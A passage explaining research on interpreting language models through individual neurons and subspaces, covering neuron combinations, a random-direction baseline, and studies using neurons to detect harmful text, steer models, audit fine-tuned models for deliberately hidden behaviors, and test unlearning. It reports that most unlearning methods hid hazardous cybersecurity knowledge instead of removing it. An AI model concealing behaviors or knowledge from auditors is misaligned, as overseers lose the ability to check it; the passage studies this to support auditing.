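Nanda also objects that a neuron's role can depend on which other neurons are active, so even a perfect description of every neuron could miss it. In his deliberately silly example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Finding such combinations is difficult because even the pairs within a single layer are too numerous to check one by one.

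Cammarata answers that each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing, much as a solved word helps with the rest of a crossword. He even suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception. The circuits that Tigges and colleagues traced are a start, since they show how neurons work together in particular cases. But they can't rule out a combination of neurons nobody has looked at, and it's hard to see how any list of descriptions could.

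Other researchers look for meaning in small subspaces, which needn't line up with individual neurons. A subspace is the set of all vectors one can build from a few chosen directions. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described what they call a J-space, made up of representations that a model can put into words. A model may be able to put part of the stream into words even if no single neuron writes that part.

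The size of such a subspace needs a baseline. If P projects vectors onto a subspace with k of the stream's d dimensions, the share of a vector v that lies inside is

‖Pv‖² / ‖v‖²

For a vector in a random direction, this share averages k/d. A subspace of 41 dimensions in a stream of 4,096 therefore holds, on average, about 1% of a random vector. The subspace is special only if it holds much more than that, or if changing it has much more effect than changing 41 random dimensions.

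Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. They selected the neurons without any training, using the passages that activated each neuron most, existing descriptions of the neurons, and J-lens readings. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

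We would expect this gap if some of the relevant information lies in combinations of neurons. But the gap may also arise only because the classifier is trained on labels that specify exactly which distinction to learn. Sparse probing can separate the two explanations because it essentially compares the best single neuron, chosen with the same labels, against a classifier that can use all the neurons.

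Neurons did better at steering, where adding a neuron's output vector to the stream changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also compared models neuron by neuron before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find behaviors deliberately hidden in them. They tested methods meant to make models unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.
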